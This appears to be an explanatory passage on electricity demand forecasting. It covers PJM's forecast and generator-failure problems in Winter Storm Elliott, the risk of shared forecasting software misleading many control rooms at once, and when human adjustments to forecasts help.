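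Before the winter, PJM had calculated an extreme peak of 143,782 MW. Staff who distrusted their models on 22 December could have planned for that figure instead of adding 2,400 MW to the forecast. This might not have made them start more stations, because on paper PJM's 158,000 MW of capacity would have covered even the extreme peak. They also needed to estimate how many stations would fail. PJM's recent experience suggested that 5–10% of generation might fail in severe cold, but by 8 a.m. on 24 December the figure was over 24%.

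Reserves worked during the eclipses because an eclipse doesn't damage the power stations that replace the solar output. In Winter Storm Elliott, the cold that raised demand also froze reserve power stations and the gas wells that supplied them. Several utilities had planned to import power if they ran short, but their neighbours were short in the same hours, and TVA and Duke lost some of their imports when they most needed them.

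Shared forecasting software could add to this risk. Itron's software forecasts about 65% of the peak demand of nine North American grid operators, according to S&P Global. A fault in it could mislead many control rooms at once, as a single vendor's update did in Australia in August 2025. Each control room might then count on buying spare power from a neighbour whose forecast has the same error. There is no evidence that such a fault caused the errors across the eastern grid.

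Human correction was most useful when staff knew the cause and could measure its effect. CAISO's staff could compare each day of lockdown with the backcast and improve their adjustment over several weeks, and eclipse forecasters could calculate their adjustment beforehand. PJM's staff had only a day or two to adjust for a holiday and a cold front, and they couldn't separate the two effects. A single corrected number will probably still be wrong in such a case, so FERC and NERC's advice to plan for a wider range is more practical than asking staff for a better guess. The range has to include supply failures, because even with a perfect demand forecast, PJM's dispatchers would have relied on thousands of megawatts that weren't available.
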